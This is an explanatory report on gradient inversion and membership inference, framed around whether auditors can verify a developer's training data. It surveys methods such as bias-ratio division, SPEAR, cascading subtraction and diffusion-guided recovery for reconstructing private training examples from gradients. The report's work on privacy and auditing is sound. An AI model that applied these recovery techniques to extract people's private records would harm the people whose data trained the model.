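# What gradients reveal about training data, and whether auditors can use them to check what a model was trained on

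## What is a gradient, and what could an auditor see of one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights a little at a time until the network makes only small errors on a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. A gradient guides each change. It is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how much the error on some examples would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Because the gradient depends on those examples, it contains information about them, and researchers have sometimes reconstructed a photograph or sentence from its gradient.

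They did this mostly out of concern for privacy. The same traces might also be useful to an auditor, meaning anyone entitled to check a developer's training, such as a regulator, a treaty inspector, a court expert or an outside evaluator. Training data affect what a model can do, including harmful tasks such as writing software exploits, and may contain copyrighted or private material. Partly for these reasons, some laws require developers to disclose something about their training data. Auditors can't rely on the developer's account alone, because a developer could show an inspector one dataset and train on another, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

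### One training step in numbers

Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight, w. If w is 2 and a training example has x = 3 and y = 9, the model predicts 6, which is 3 too low. The loss measures the error, and here it is the square of the shortfall, 3² = 9. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (prediction − y) × x, or 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18. Because the model has only one weight, this slope is the whole gradient. It is negative, so raising w slightly lowers the loss.

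The rule for changing the weights is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses to control the size of each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, w moves from 2 to 2.18. The model now predicts 6.54, and the loss falls from 9 to about 6.05.

Developers rarely train on one example at a time. They group examples into batches and average the gradients. Adding a second example with x = 1 and y = 1, whose gradient is 2, changes the average from −18 to −8, so w moves to 2.08 instead. Someone who sees only the average does not see the two individual gradients.

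Even the −18 does not determine which example produced it, since x = 1 and y = 11 would give the same value. There are two unknowns and only one equation. A real model's gradient may contain billions of numbers, each giving an equation, while a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains only 3,072 unknowns. This surplus of equations is the basic reason recovery is possible, and averaging over a batch reduces it.

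The same rule applies to language models. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is high when the actual next token had a low probability.

An optimizer is the procedure that turns a gradient into a change of weights. The rule above is the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent, but developers of large language models mostly use the Adam family, according to *LLMTailor* (2026). Adam keeps a running mean and a running variance of past gradients, and its step depends on both. The change in the weights is then no longer just a scaled copy of the current gradient, which makes it harder to infer one from the other.

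Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first pre-train it on a huge general dataset, which can take thousands of processors weeks or months. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, but it takes fewer examples and fewer steps to get from the starting weights to the final ones.

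### Who ever receives a gradient?

Most research on gradient inversion, which means reconstructing training examples from a gradient, concerns federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data that people would rather keep on their phones, such as photos and everything they type. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each participant calculates an update from its own data and sends back only the update, and the server averages the updates it receives. The method is used in phone keyboards, healthcare and finance.

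A footnote in that founding paper already describes a small gradient inversion, using a simple text model with one weight for each word in the dictionary. A word the user never typed plays no part in the predictions, so nudging its weight changes nothing, and its entry in the gradient is exactly zero. The non-zero entries therefore list the words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues expected denser models to be harder to attack, but not safe, and wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral".

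What the server receives depends on the variant. In FedSGD, the simpler one, each participant puts all its data into one batch and sends the gradient of a single step. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each participant takes several steps and sends the resulting weights, so the server can calculate only the total change. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, complain that inversion studies often assume a single step when practical systems take many. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which attacks image models, still defaults to one step on one image, although it also tries larger batches and several steps.

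An auditor of a large language model deals instead with central training, in which the developer holds all the data and runs every step in its own or rented data centres. Processors exchange gradients with one another, but no outsider receives them. The scale also differs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a model with about 7 billion weights. Each pre-training step averages the gradient over 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens, and the run covers 5.93 trillion tokens, so it takes about 1.4 million steps. The larger model in the family uses twice as many tokens per step.

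Nobody normally keeps the gradients from such a run. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GoCkpt*, describe them as "retained only within the corresponding step". Keeping them all would take too much space. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1.4 million of them would take up about 20,000 terabytes. But some systems do store gradients. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems*, store compressed ones so that a crashed run can restart from almost any step with little overhead.

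Developers do keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Hardware fails, in large runs sometimes as often as every 45 minutes, and without a recent copy the developer would have to start again. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a checkpoint usually includes: the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the state of the random number generator. With Adam, the optimizer's state is twice the size of the weights, and part of it is the running mean of gradients. A full checkpoint therefore contains an average of recent gradients, which a release of the weights alone does not.

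### Three things an observer might hold

Of the kinds of gradient information an auditor might see, the gradient of a single training step reveals the most about the training data. A server in FedSGD has this gradient, and a developer has it while the step is running.

An auditor with two checkpoints can subtract the earlier one from the later one to get a weight difference. The one-weight model from the earlier example stood at 2.08 after its first batch. A second step on x = 2 and y = 4 has a gradient of 0.64 and brings w down to 2.0736. An observer with only the first and last values can calculate a difference of 0.0736, but cannot see that it consists of one step of +0.08 and another of −0.0064. In real runs, the difference usually combines far more steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how language models develop, uses public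 Olmo 3 checkpoints that are 1,000 steps apart near the end of pre-training. The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints combines the effects of 512,000 sequences. Only a few model families, including Olmo, LLM360 and Pythia, have public checkpoints from the middle of training. An auditor can also calculate a weight difference for fine-tuning if the developer publishes the model from before and after.

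Finally, an observer may have only the finished weights, like anyone who downloads an open-weight model. In the toy example, that observer would have the number 2.0736 but no record of the weight's starting value. People who use a closed model through a website have even less, because they see only its answers.

### Three tasks for an auditor

An auditor might want to recover training examples that nobody has told them about, which is gradient inversion in the strict sense. This task assumes the auditor knows the least about the data and the most about the gradient. According to Du and colleagues, it requires at least the gradient, the model that produced it, the dimensions of the data (such as image resolution) and the number of examples. Many published attacks also assume more, such as a similar dataset, the participant's training settings, or a server that tampers with the model to make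 the gradients leak data. To interpret a reported recovery rate, an auditor needs to know which of these extra assumptions it depends on.

The auditor may instead already have a candidate, such as a novel or a patient's record, and want to know whether the developer trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference. It requires some access to the model or its gradients, and a set of similar examples that were certainly not in the training data, for comparison. Other things equal, this should be easier than recovery, because the auditor can calculate the gradient the candidate would have produced and look for it, rather than search every possible text. Even if a batch is too large to recover individual examples from, the auditor might still be able to tell that it contained the candidate.

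To check a developer's declaration, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, assume that the developer hands over a training record: the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether training on these data produces the model's weights. An honest record should pass with high probability, and a false one should fail with high probability, even if the developer used a lot of computing to forge it. The auditor therefore needs very broad access but does not have to guess at the data. The obvious method is to repeat the entire training, but that takes as much computing as the original run. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all developers together spend on training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*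 (2023), an earlier proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, rejects the method for the same reason and adds that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data and weights.

Evidence for one task does not carry over to the others. Being able to recover a photograph from a phone's gradient is weak evidence that an inspector could catch a false declaration about trillions of training tokens, and failing to recover anything would not show that the declaration can't be checked.

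### Measuring success

The basic measure of how closely a recovered image matches the original is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between their pixels. Studies usually convert this to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher values mean closer copies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.1 in every pixel gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, and an error of 0.01 gives 40. Two other measures try to come closer to human judgement. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and reaches 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the internal values that a separate, trained network produces for each image, and lower scores mean closer matches. All of these measures are averages, so a recovered image can score well even when the one detail that mattered, such as a face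 or a number plate, is too blurred to recognise.

For text, the strictest measure is the share of tokens recovered in the right place. The ROUGE scores are less strict. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the original is "the patient missed two appointments" and the recovered text is "two appointments the patient missed", ROUGE-1 is 100%, ROUGE-2 is 75% and ROUGE-L is 60%. A high ROUGE-1 alone can mean that an attacker has the right words in a useless order, though the words are enough for some purposes.

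Membership inference gives each candidate example a score. The usual summary of a test's performance is the AUROC, the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training data. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect test. Very different tests can have the same AUROC. For example, one test might identify a tenth of the training examples with certainty and score the rest at random, while another raises every training example's score by the same small amount. Both can have an AUROC of 55%. But if the auditor sets the threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of unused examples, the first test catches about 11% of the training examples and the second fewer than 2%.

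For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) urged researchers to report the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. One well-known attack in its comparison detected nothing at that level. This measure matters even more for an auditor than for a privacy researcher, because an auditor's false positive is a false accusation.

Even a test with a low false positive rate can produce mostly wrong flags if the developer used few of the tested documents. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. A test that detects half of the used documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 50 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) ask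 that at least 95% of flags be correct when one candidate in ten is a real training example. A test that detects half of the real examples would meet that standard only with a false positive rate below about 0.3%.

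## When can training examples be calculated exactly from a gradient?

In the previous section's one-weight model, the examples x = 3, y = 9 and x = 1, y = 11 both produced a slope of −18. A second adjustable number removes the ambiguity. Suppose the model predicts w × x + b, where b, called the bias, is a constant that training also adjusts and is currently 0. The slope of the loss with respect to b is 2 × (prediction − y), which is −6 for the first example and −18 for the second. The weight's slope is the same expression multiplied by x, so dividing it by the bias's slope gives x. This is −18 ÷ −6 = 3 for the first example and −18 ÷ −18 = 1 for the second. The observer, who knows the model, can then calculate its prediction for x and use the bias's slope to find y.

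### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

The same division works in a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives all the input values. A neuron multiplies each value by a weight and adds its bias to the total:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Raising w₁ by a tiny amount changes z by x₁ times that amount, while raising b changes z by exactly that amount. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. The gradient is then c × x₁ for the first weight, c × x₂ for the second, and so on, and simply c for the bias. The observer doesn't know c, but it cancels:

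input = weight gradient ÷ bias gradient

If a gradient was computed on a single example, the input to a fully connected layer can be calculated exactly from any one of its neurons whose bias gradient is not zero. Dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives the input. In the network's first layer, this is the training example itself. In later layers, it is the output of the earlier layers for that example.

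*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), which asks whether Apple's cloud system can prove that it does not learn from certain images, demonstrates the calculation on 27 photographs. For each photograph, a program took one training step on a 64-by-64-pixel version and kept the gradients of a single first-layer neuron. All 27 images could be recovered from these gradients by division, with no pixel off by more than 0.00000006, which is rounding error. The recovered images were the small versions given to the network, not the original files. The paper credits the method to Phong and colleagues and stresses that the conditions are narrow, since each gradient came from a single photograph.

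### What a batch does to the ratio

In a batch, each example has its own c at each neuron. The neuron's weight gradient is the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its c, and the bias gradient is the sum of the c's. (Averaging divides both by the batch size, which makes no difference to the ratio.)

Suppose a batch has two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose c values at neuron A are 0.2 and 0.3. The neuron's weight gradient is then (0.2, 0.3) and its bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.4, 0.6), which is 40% of the first example plus 60% of the second. This ratio alone doesn't show how to separate the two examples.

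The shares always add up to one, but some can be negative. If the second c were −0.1, the ratio would be (2, −1), which lies outside the range of both examples. Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the possible ratios are still limited because the shares add up to one. With two examples, every neuron's ratio lies on the straight line through both of them. With 20 images, the ratios lie in a flat space of at most 19 dimensions, however many pixels each image has.

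Some neurons' gradients don't mix examples because of ReLU, a common rule that sets a neuron's output to z if z is positive and to zero otherwise. When the output is zero, changing the weights slightly doesn't change it, so the example adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. Suppose a neuron B has a positive output for the first example only, with a c of 0.1. Its weight gradient is (0.1, 0) and its bias gradient is 0.1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (1, 0), an exact copy of the first example. Researchers say that neuron B isolates the example.

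The geometry of a batch limits which examples a neuron can isolate. A neuron's weights and bias define a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs, and the neuron fires only for inputs on one side. To isolate an example, the boundary must leave that example alone on the firing side. If five examples are points on paper, four at the corners of a square and one in the middle, a straight line can cut off any corner, but no line separates the middle point from the other four. In any number of dimensions, a neuron can isolate only the examples at the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every example.

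In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) proved limits on the expected number of corners in random data, and so on how many examples isolation can recover. For n examples of d values each, spread evenly through a ball, this number grows no faster than n to the power (d − 1)/(d + 1). With two values per example, that is the cube root of n, so a batch 1,000 times larger gives only about ten times as many recoverable examples. For data spread through a cube or along bell curves, the number grows even more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of n. In all three cases, for a fixed d, the recoverable share of the batch falls towards zero as the batch grows.

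The effect of this limit depends on d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which makes the exponent for the ball 0.9993, so the limit has little effect. It has a large effect on tables with few columns, such as many medical and financial records. It may also affect real images more than the formula suggests, because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, as Diana, Nusser and colleagues note.

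### Subtracting what has already come out

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets past this limit by subtracting the contributions of examples already recovered. In the batch of two, neuron B yielded (1, 0). The observer has a copy of the model, so they can run (1, 0) through it and calculate that its c at neuron A is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 × (1, 0) from A's weight gradient leaves (0, 0.3), and subtracting 0.2 from its bias gradient leaves 0.3. The ratio at A is now (0, 1), which is the second example. In the square of five points, subtracting the corners in the same way would let the observer recover the point in the middle.

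Calculating c requires the example's label (such as what a picture shows) as well as the example, because the loss depends on both. The procedure tries every possible label and compares the bias gradient each would produce with the observed one, which the true label matches exactly. This comparison also filters out mixtures, since a mixture doesn't correspond to a single example and generally no label produces a match. Subtracting a mixture would corrupt every later step.

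In each round, the procedure calculates the ratio at every neuron, keeps the candidates that pass the test and subtracts them all at once. It stops when a round finds nothing new. It closely resembles the decoding of Luby transform codes, which rebuild a message from combinations of randomly chosen pieces of it.

The process can start because neurons fire very unevenly. If each neuron fired on a random half of a batch of 100 images, the chance that a given neuron fired on exactly one image would be about 1 in 10²⁸. In practice, a neuron whose weights point against the average image stays silent on typical images and fires only on odd ones, so the odd images, often visibly darker than the rest, are recovered first. In one run with a batch of 256 and 1,024 randomly initialised neurons, the first round recovered 17 images and the next four recovered 18, 13, 10 and 3. The process then stalled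 at 61 images, or 24% of the batch. Subtraction had more than tripled the number of images recovered by isolation alone, but an auditor would have seen a sample skewed towards unusual images.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the method on eight datasets with a passive observer, who looks at the gradient without altering the model. The average shares of examples recovered from one gradient were:

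| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
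| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The headline figure of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but not for the other datasets. On all eight datasets, the figure drops steeply by a batch size of 256. The abstract also attributes the result to an "honestly trained network", but the passive tests used a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons with weights at their random starting values. Training changes which neurons fire on which examples, and the paper doesn't report whether the cascade of subtractions still works after training. The calculations also used 64-bit numbers, whereas the previous section assumed a 16-bit (two-byte) format for a large model's gradient. Rounding errors could matter more with fewer bits, because each subtraction passes them on to the next.

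### Telling a genuine recovery from a mixture

People can often see when a recovered photograph is wrong, but errors in recovered tables of numbers are much harder to spot, because a blend of two people's ages, incomes and working hours can look like a third person. An auditor therefore needs some proof that a recovered record is real before using it as evidence.

The attack that Diana, Nusser and colleagues built in 2025 goes beyond isolation by using a server that alters the model over several rounds, and it can recover batches of up to 4,096 examples. But if it stops early, it mixes real records with false ones. In a later test on 2,048 census income records, it had recovered nearly 1,000 correctly after four rounds, along with about 430 false ones, and the attacker had no way to tell which were real.

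Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported that test in *No More Guessing* and proposed VGIA, an attack with a built-in certificate. The server gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so their boundaries run parallel and cut the data into slices. Subtracting the suitably scaled gradients of neighbouring neurons cancels the contribution of every record outside the slice between them. This leaves the slice's total, the sum of its records, each multiplied by some coefficient. In the next round, the server cuts the slice more finely and redraws the weights of the network's last layer at random, which changes the coefficients.

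The attacker gets the certificate by comparing the two rounds. Suppose a slice contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its total in the first round is (0.2, 0.3). If both records share a slice in the second round, its total might be (0.4, 0.1). No multiple of (0.4, 0.1) equals (0.2, 0.3), so the slice must hold more than one record. If the new cut has separated them, the two totals might be (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.1). Half of the first plus three times the second gives the old total, so the attacker can conclude that each slice holds exactly one record. The proof requires the records in the slice to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

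On the census data, VGIA recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. The older attack needed 20 rounds, even with a setting tuned to the data in a way no real attacker could. But VGIA requires a server that can alter the model and have the participant compute gradients on the same records repeatedly, which an auditor who holds a stored gradient from an ordinary run can't do. The label test in the subtraction method is more useful to such an auditor because it needs only the model and one gradient.

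### Splitting the gradient into its parts

Another way to separate a batch starts from the whole layer instead of single neurons. The layer's weight gradient is a table with one row per neuron and one column per input value. Each row mixes the same examples in different proportions, so the table's rank, meaning its number of independent rows, can't exceed the number of examples. For a batch of 20, a table with 1,000 rows has a rank of at most 20. Bouros and Liavas explain that, without added noise, an observer can typically tell the batch size from the rank.

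The table is the product of two smaller ones:

weight gradient = C × X

X has one row per example, and C lists each example's c at each neuron. Standard software can split the gradient into two tables of these sizes, but there are infinitely many ways to split it, and nearly all of them give blends of the examples instead of the examples themselves.

*SPEAR* (2024) uses ReLU to find the right split. At the start of training, neurons output zero about half the time, so about half the entries of C are zero. Blending the columns of C fills in most of those zeros, which makes a wrong split easy to recognise. The algorithm draws a random set of neurons, one fewer than the number of examples, and calculates the blend of columns that is zero at all of them. If those neurons all output zero on the same example, the blend is that example's own column, and it will also be zero at about half of the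 other neurons. Otherwise, the blend has few other zeros and the algorithm discards it. Once the algorithm has a column for every example, it uses the bias gradients to set the scale. Finally, it runs the recovered examples through the layer to check whether the right neurons are active.

*SPEAR* recovered 99% of batches of 20 images up to rounding error, including ImageNet photographs at 720 by 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. But the chance that a draw succeeds roughly halves with each added example, and a batch of 16 takes about 180,000 draws on average. With 200 neurons per layer, the success rate fell from 99% of batches at 20 images to 63% at 24, because more of the searches reached their limit of two billion draws. In practice, the method works only up to about 25 images. The paper also shows that far larger batches could be recovered with high probability given unlimited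 computing time, so the method is limited in these networks by the time the search takes, not by a lack of information in the gradient.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random draws with an optimisation method that moves step by step towards columns with more zeros, and its running time grows much more slowly. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 65 images tested, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. Wider layers make it possible to recover larger batches because each neuron adds another mixture of the same images. With 4,000 neurons, the method recovered every batch of 150 and, with the better of two optimisers, 77% of batches of 210.

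Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi present their results as an advance on the figure of 65, but the two papers measure success differently. *SPEAR++* counts whole batches recovered with near-perfect average quality, while the subtraction method's percentages refer to single images. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 neurons, the two methods perform about equally at a batch size of around 65. Subtraction does better on larger batches, where it recovers some of the images, such as two-thirds of them at a batch size of 128.

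*SPEAR* also tested its method on trained networks, using handwritten digits in batches of 10. The method worked at least as well as it did on untrained networks, apart from a slight dip around the thousandth training step, when some columns of C had fewer zeros. The test was small, but it suggests that the method does not depend on random starting weights.

### When does one gradient determine the data?

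These experiments do not show whether the examples behind a gradient are ever provably unique. Finding them is NP-complete in general, even for a single example, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, one gradient from an untrained network is enough to determine the batch, and that an efficient algorithm can recover it.

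Their main theorem concerns a network with one layer of m randomly weighted neurons and a single output. The batch contains B examples of d values each, all scaled to the same length and linearly independent. If B is at most about the fourth root of d, and m is at least on the order of d, the algorithm recovers the labels exactly and the inputs approximately. The bound on the average error shrinks in proportion to √(d/m), so quadrupling the number of neurons halves it. The bound is worse when the examples are nearly linearly dependent. For an image with 3,072 values, the fourth root is about 7, so the efficient version covers only tiny batches, even ignoring the constants and logarithms that the theorem leaves out.

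The proof treats each neuron as a measurement of the batch along a random direction. Combining enough measurements gives an estimate of a three-dimensional array built from the examples. If the examples are independent, this array can be split into factors in only one way, and those factors are the examples. A two-dimensional array such as the weight gradient can be split in many ways, which is why *SPEAR* has to look for zeros.

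Whether training examples can be calculated exactly depends on the activation function, the rule that turns z into a neuron's output. ReLU and the smoother tanh and sigmoid functions all allow it. If the output is z itself, the gradient contains only one weighted sum of all the examples, so they cannot be separated. If the output is z squared, the gradient reveals the space that the examples span but not the individual examples.

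Independence alone is enough for an observer with unlimited computing power to recover the examples from the gradient. The other conditions make the calculation fast. Wang and colleagues infer that when an attack fails, the cause is usually a poor search rather than missing information. That seems reasonable for the networks they study, but it's hard to justify for real ones. For deeper networks, their proof sets the weights of the earlier layers so that those layers preserve the input, which ordinary training would not do. Their main experiments used synthetic batches of two examples and a layer of 5,000 neurons.

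### Which models does this leave out?

The exact methods recover training examples only if those examples enter a fully connected layer directly, and most of the methods also need ReLU. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, don't meet the first condition. Their first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter's gradient adds up contributions from every position, so even a single image behaves like a batch of patches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave such networks to future work.

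Many convolutional networks have fully connected layers near the end. In VGG16, an older example, *SPEAR* recovered the values entering the first such layer almost perfectly for batches of 16. Turning those values back into images took a separate, approximate step. The resulting images had an LPIPS (a measure of perceptual difference from the originals) of 0.36, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method and close to zero for *SPEAR*'s exact recoveries. Some attacks alter the model to make the values entering the layer easier to recover. *ARES* (2026) sets the weights and biases of a fully connected layer to separate the examples in a batch, but it still has to search for the inputs that would produce the values it recovers.

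Exact recovery is even harder for transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models. *TIGER* (2026) describes one method, APRIL, that recovers a transformer's input exactly without tampering, but only from a batch of one. A language model applies the same weights to every token, so one passage of text already acts as a batch. Other attacks exploit the low-rank structure of its gradients, but the simple ratio seldom applies. Many recent language models have no biases, so there is no bias gradient to divide by. Many also use activation functions that rarely output an exact zero, and according to Bouros and Liavas, the guarantees of *SPEAR* and *SPEAR++* do not directly extend to such functions.

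Small, fully connected networks are therefore the most vulnerable to exact recovery of their training examples. Developers commonly use these networks for tabular data, such as medical and financial records.

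## How well can images be recovered by searching for a matching gradient?

Dividing one gradient entry by another rarely works on convolutional networks or image transformers, but an observer who has the model can search for the image instead. Software starts from random noise, calculates the gradient that noise would have produced, and measures its distance from the observed gradient. It then calculates how changing each pixel would affect that distance, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

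In the model with one weight and one bias, the weight is 2, the bias is 0, and the observed gradient is −18 for the weight and −6 for the bias. The search starts with a guess of x = 1 and y = 5, which gives a gradient of −6 for both. The bias entries match, but the weight entries differ by 12, so the squared distance is 144. A guess of x = 2 and y = 7 gives −12 and −6, which reduces the squared distance to 36. At x = 3 and y = 9, the distance is zero and the search has found the example.

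For real images, most methods add a penalty for unnatural pictures. The search then looks for the image with the lowest value of:

distance(image's gradient, observed gradient) + α × penalty(image)

The observer chooses α, the weight on the penalty. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckled noise and low for smooth surfaces. For a batch, the search adjusts all the images together and compares their average gradient with the observed one.

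### From small images to batches of photographs

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used the squared distance and no penalty. Their observer knew the network, its current weights and the gradient, and searched for both the image and its label. They recovered digits, small photographs and faces almost perfectly, in batches of up to 8 and at sizes up to 64 by 64 pixels. With batches, the search at first converged very slowly, because the order of the images doesn't affect the average gradient and a batch of 8 therefore has 40,320 equally good solutions. They sped it up by updating one image at a time.

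The network was easy to attack. Zhu and colleagues report using ResNet-56, a convolutional network, but they gave it random weights, replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function and removed the strides, which make filters skip pixels. The search requires calculating how the gradient itself changes with each pixel, which is hard with ReLU because of its sharp corner. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, objected that the only tangible results were for a four-layer network.

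Geiping and colleagues changed the distance to one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already handles an example, while its direction carries information about the example's content. They also added a total variation penalty, switched to the Adam optimizer and assumed that the observer knew the labels.

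On 100 CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels, the older search did better than the new one on the small, smooth, untrained network, with a PSNR of 46 decibels against 18. On a trained ResNet, the older search failed, at 6.9 decibels, while the new one reached 14.0 and produced recognisable pictures. In a smaller test, going back to the old optimizer lowered the new search's PSNR by 15 decibels, going back to the squared distance lowered it by 5, and dropping total variation lowered it by only 0.2.

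The new search also recovered single ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152, with very uneven results. Two pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, but the search recovered almost nothing usable of a black swan. When it used the averaged gradient of 100 small CIFAR-100 images, most of the recovered pictures were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed their subject.

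Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, introduced GradInversion, which recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from ResNet-50 gradients computed on batches of 8 to 48 images. It inferred the labels from the signs of the entries in the last layer's gradient, with over 98% accuracy for batches of 64, provided no two images shared a label.

The most important addition used batch normalization, in which layers rescale a network's internal values using the mean and variance over the current batch. Many image networks have these layers, which store running averages of the statistics during training. Yin and colleagues penalised images whose internal statistics differed from a target. The target can be the stored averages, which describe typical training images, but the exact statistics of the hidden batch work better, and processors exchange them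 in some distributed training. Reconstructions of a batch of 8 images reached a PSNR of 12.9 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.48 (lower is better) with the exact statistics, compared with 11.2 and 0.63 with the stored averages. Random noise scored 10.0 and 1.35.

The main GradInversion results therefore depend on leaked information besides the gradient. Researchers disagree about whether a real observer would have it, as part of a wider dispute about which settings are realistic. The recovered images are also far from exact. Their PSNR of 12.9 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 23% of the full range, even though Yin and colleagues aligned each image with its original before scoring.

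### Adding a generative model

A generative model, trained to produce new images that resemble its training images, captures much more about what photographs look like than smoothness and internal statistics do. *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, for example, searches only among the images such a model can produce. The generator turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. This leaves far fewer unknowns and rules out many false solutions, but it also rules out the true image if the generator can't produce it.

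Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, and the observed gradient can steer each step. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts the finished image at every step, calculates its gradient and shifts the next step to bring that gradient closer to the observed one. The diffusion model can be trained on any image collection, even one unlike the hidden data. The method is designed for gradients to which a participant has added noise as a defence. A setting controls the balance between following the observed gradient and following the diffusion model's own sampling.

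*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) cleans up the output of an existing attack without changing the attack itself. The attacker first runs the attack on public images similar to the hidden ones, producing about 106,000 pairs of damaged and original images. A denoising model trained on these pairs learns to undo the damage this particular attack causes. In one test, the underlying attack separated the images at a fully connected layer of a VGG-16 network and then searched for images that fitted. PSNR was about 15 decibels for every batch size from 4 to 256. A second test used faces, a ResNet-18 and updates from several training steps.

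Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, trained a model to turn gradients directly into images. Its structure follows the gradient calculation in reverse. The attacker needs about 10,000 examples with their gradients, but not the target model's weights or the labels. Chen and Liu assume the attacker gets these examples by feeding images to one hacked participant. Training took just over two hours on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small convolutional network. The recovered images had an average PSNR of 20.4 decibels, and each took 0.0025 seconds to recover, compared with about 1,900 seconds for the search of Geiping and colleagues. Results improved further when Chen and Liu started that search from their model's output instead of noise.

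The table compares each underlying attack alone with the same attack plus a generative model.

| Source | Data and network | PSNR alone | PSNR with generative model | LPIPS alone | LPIPS with generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carletti and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-16, batch of 256 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Carletti and colleagues | VGGFace2 faces, ResNet-18, batch of 16 | 17.8 | 19.5 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
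| Chen and Liu | CIFAR-10, LeNet | 11.3 | 31.3 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| Chen and Liu | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.8 | 31.3 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Chen and Liu | ImageNet, ResNet | 9.2 | 16.8 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Chen and Liu | ImageNet, vision transformer | 7.6 | 17.2 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

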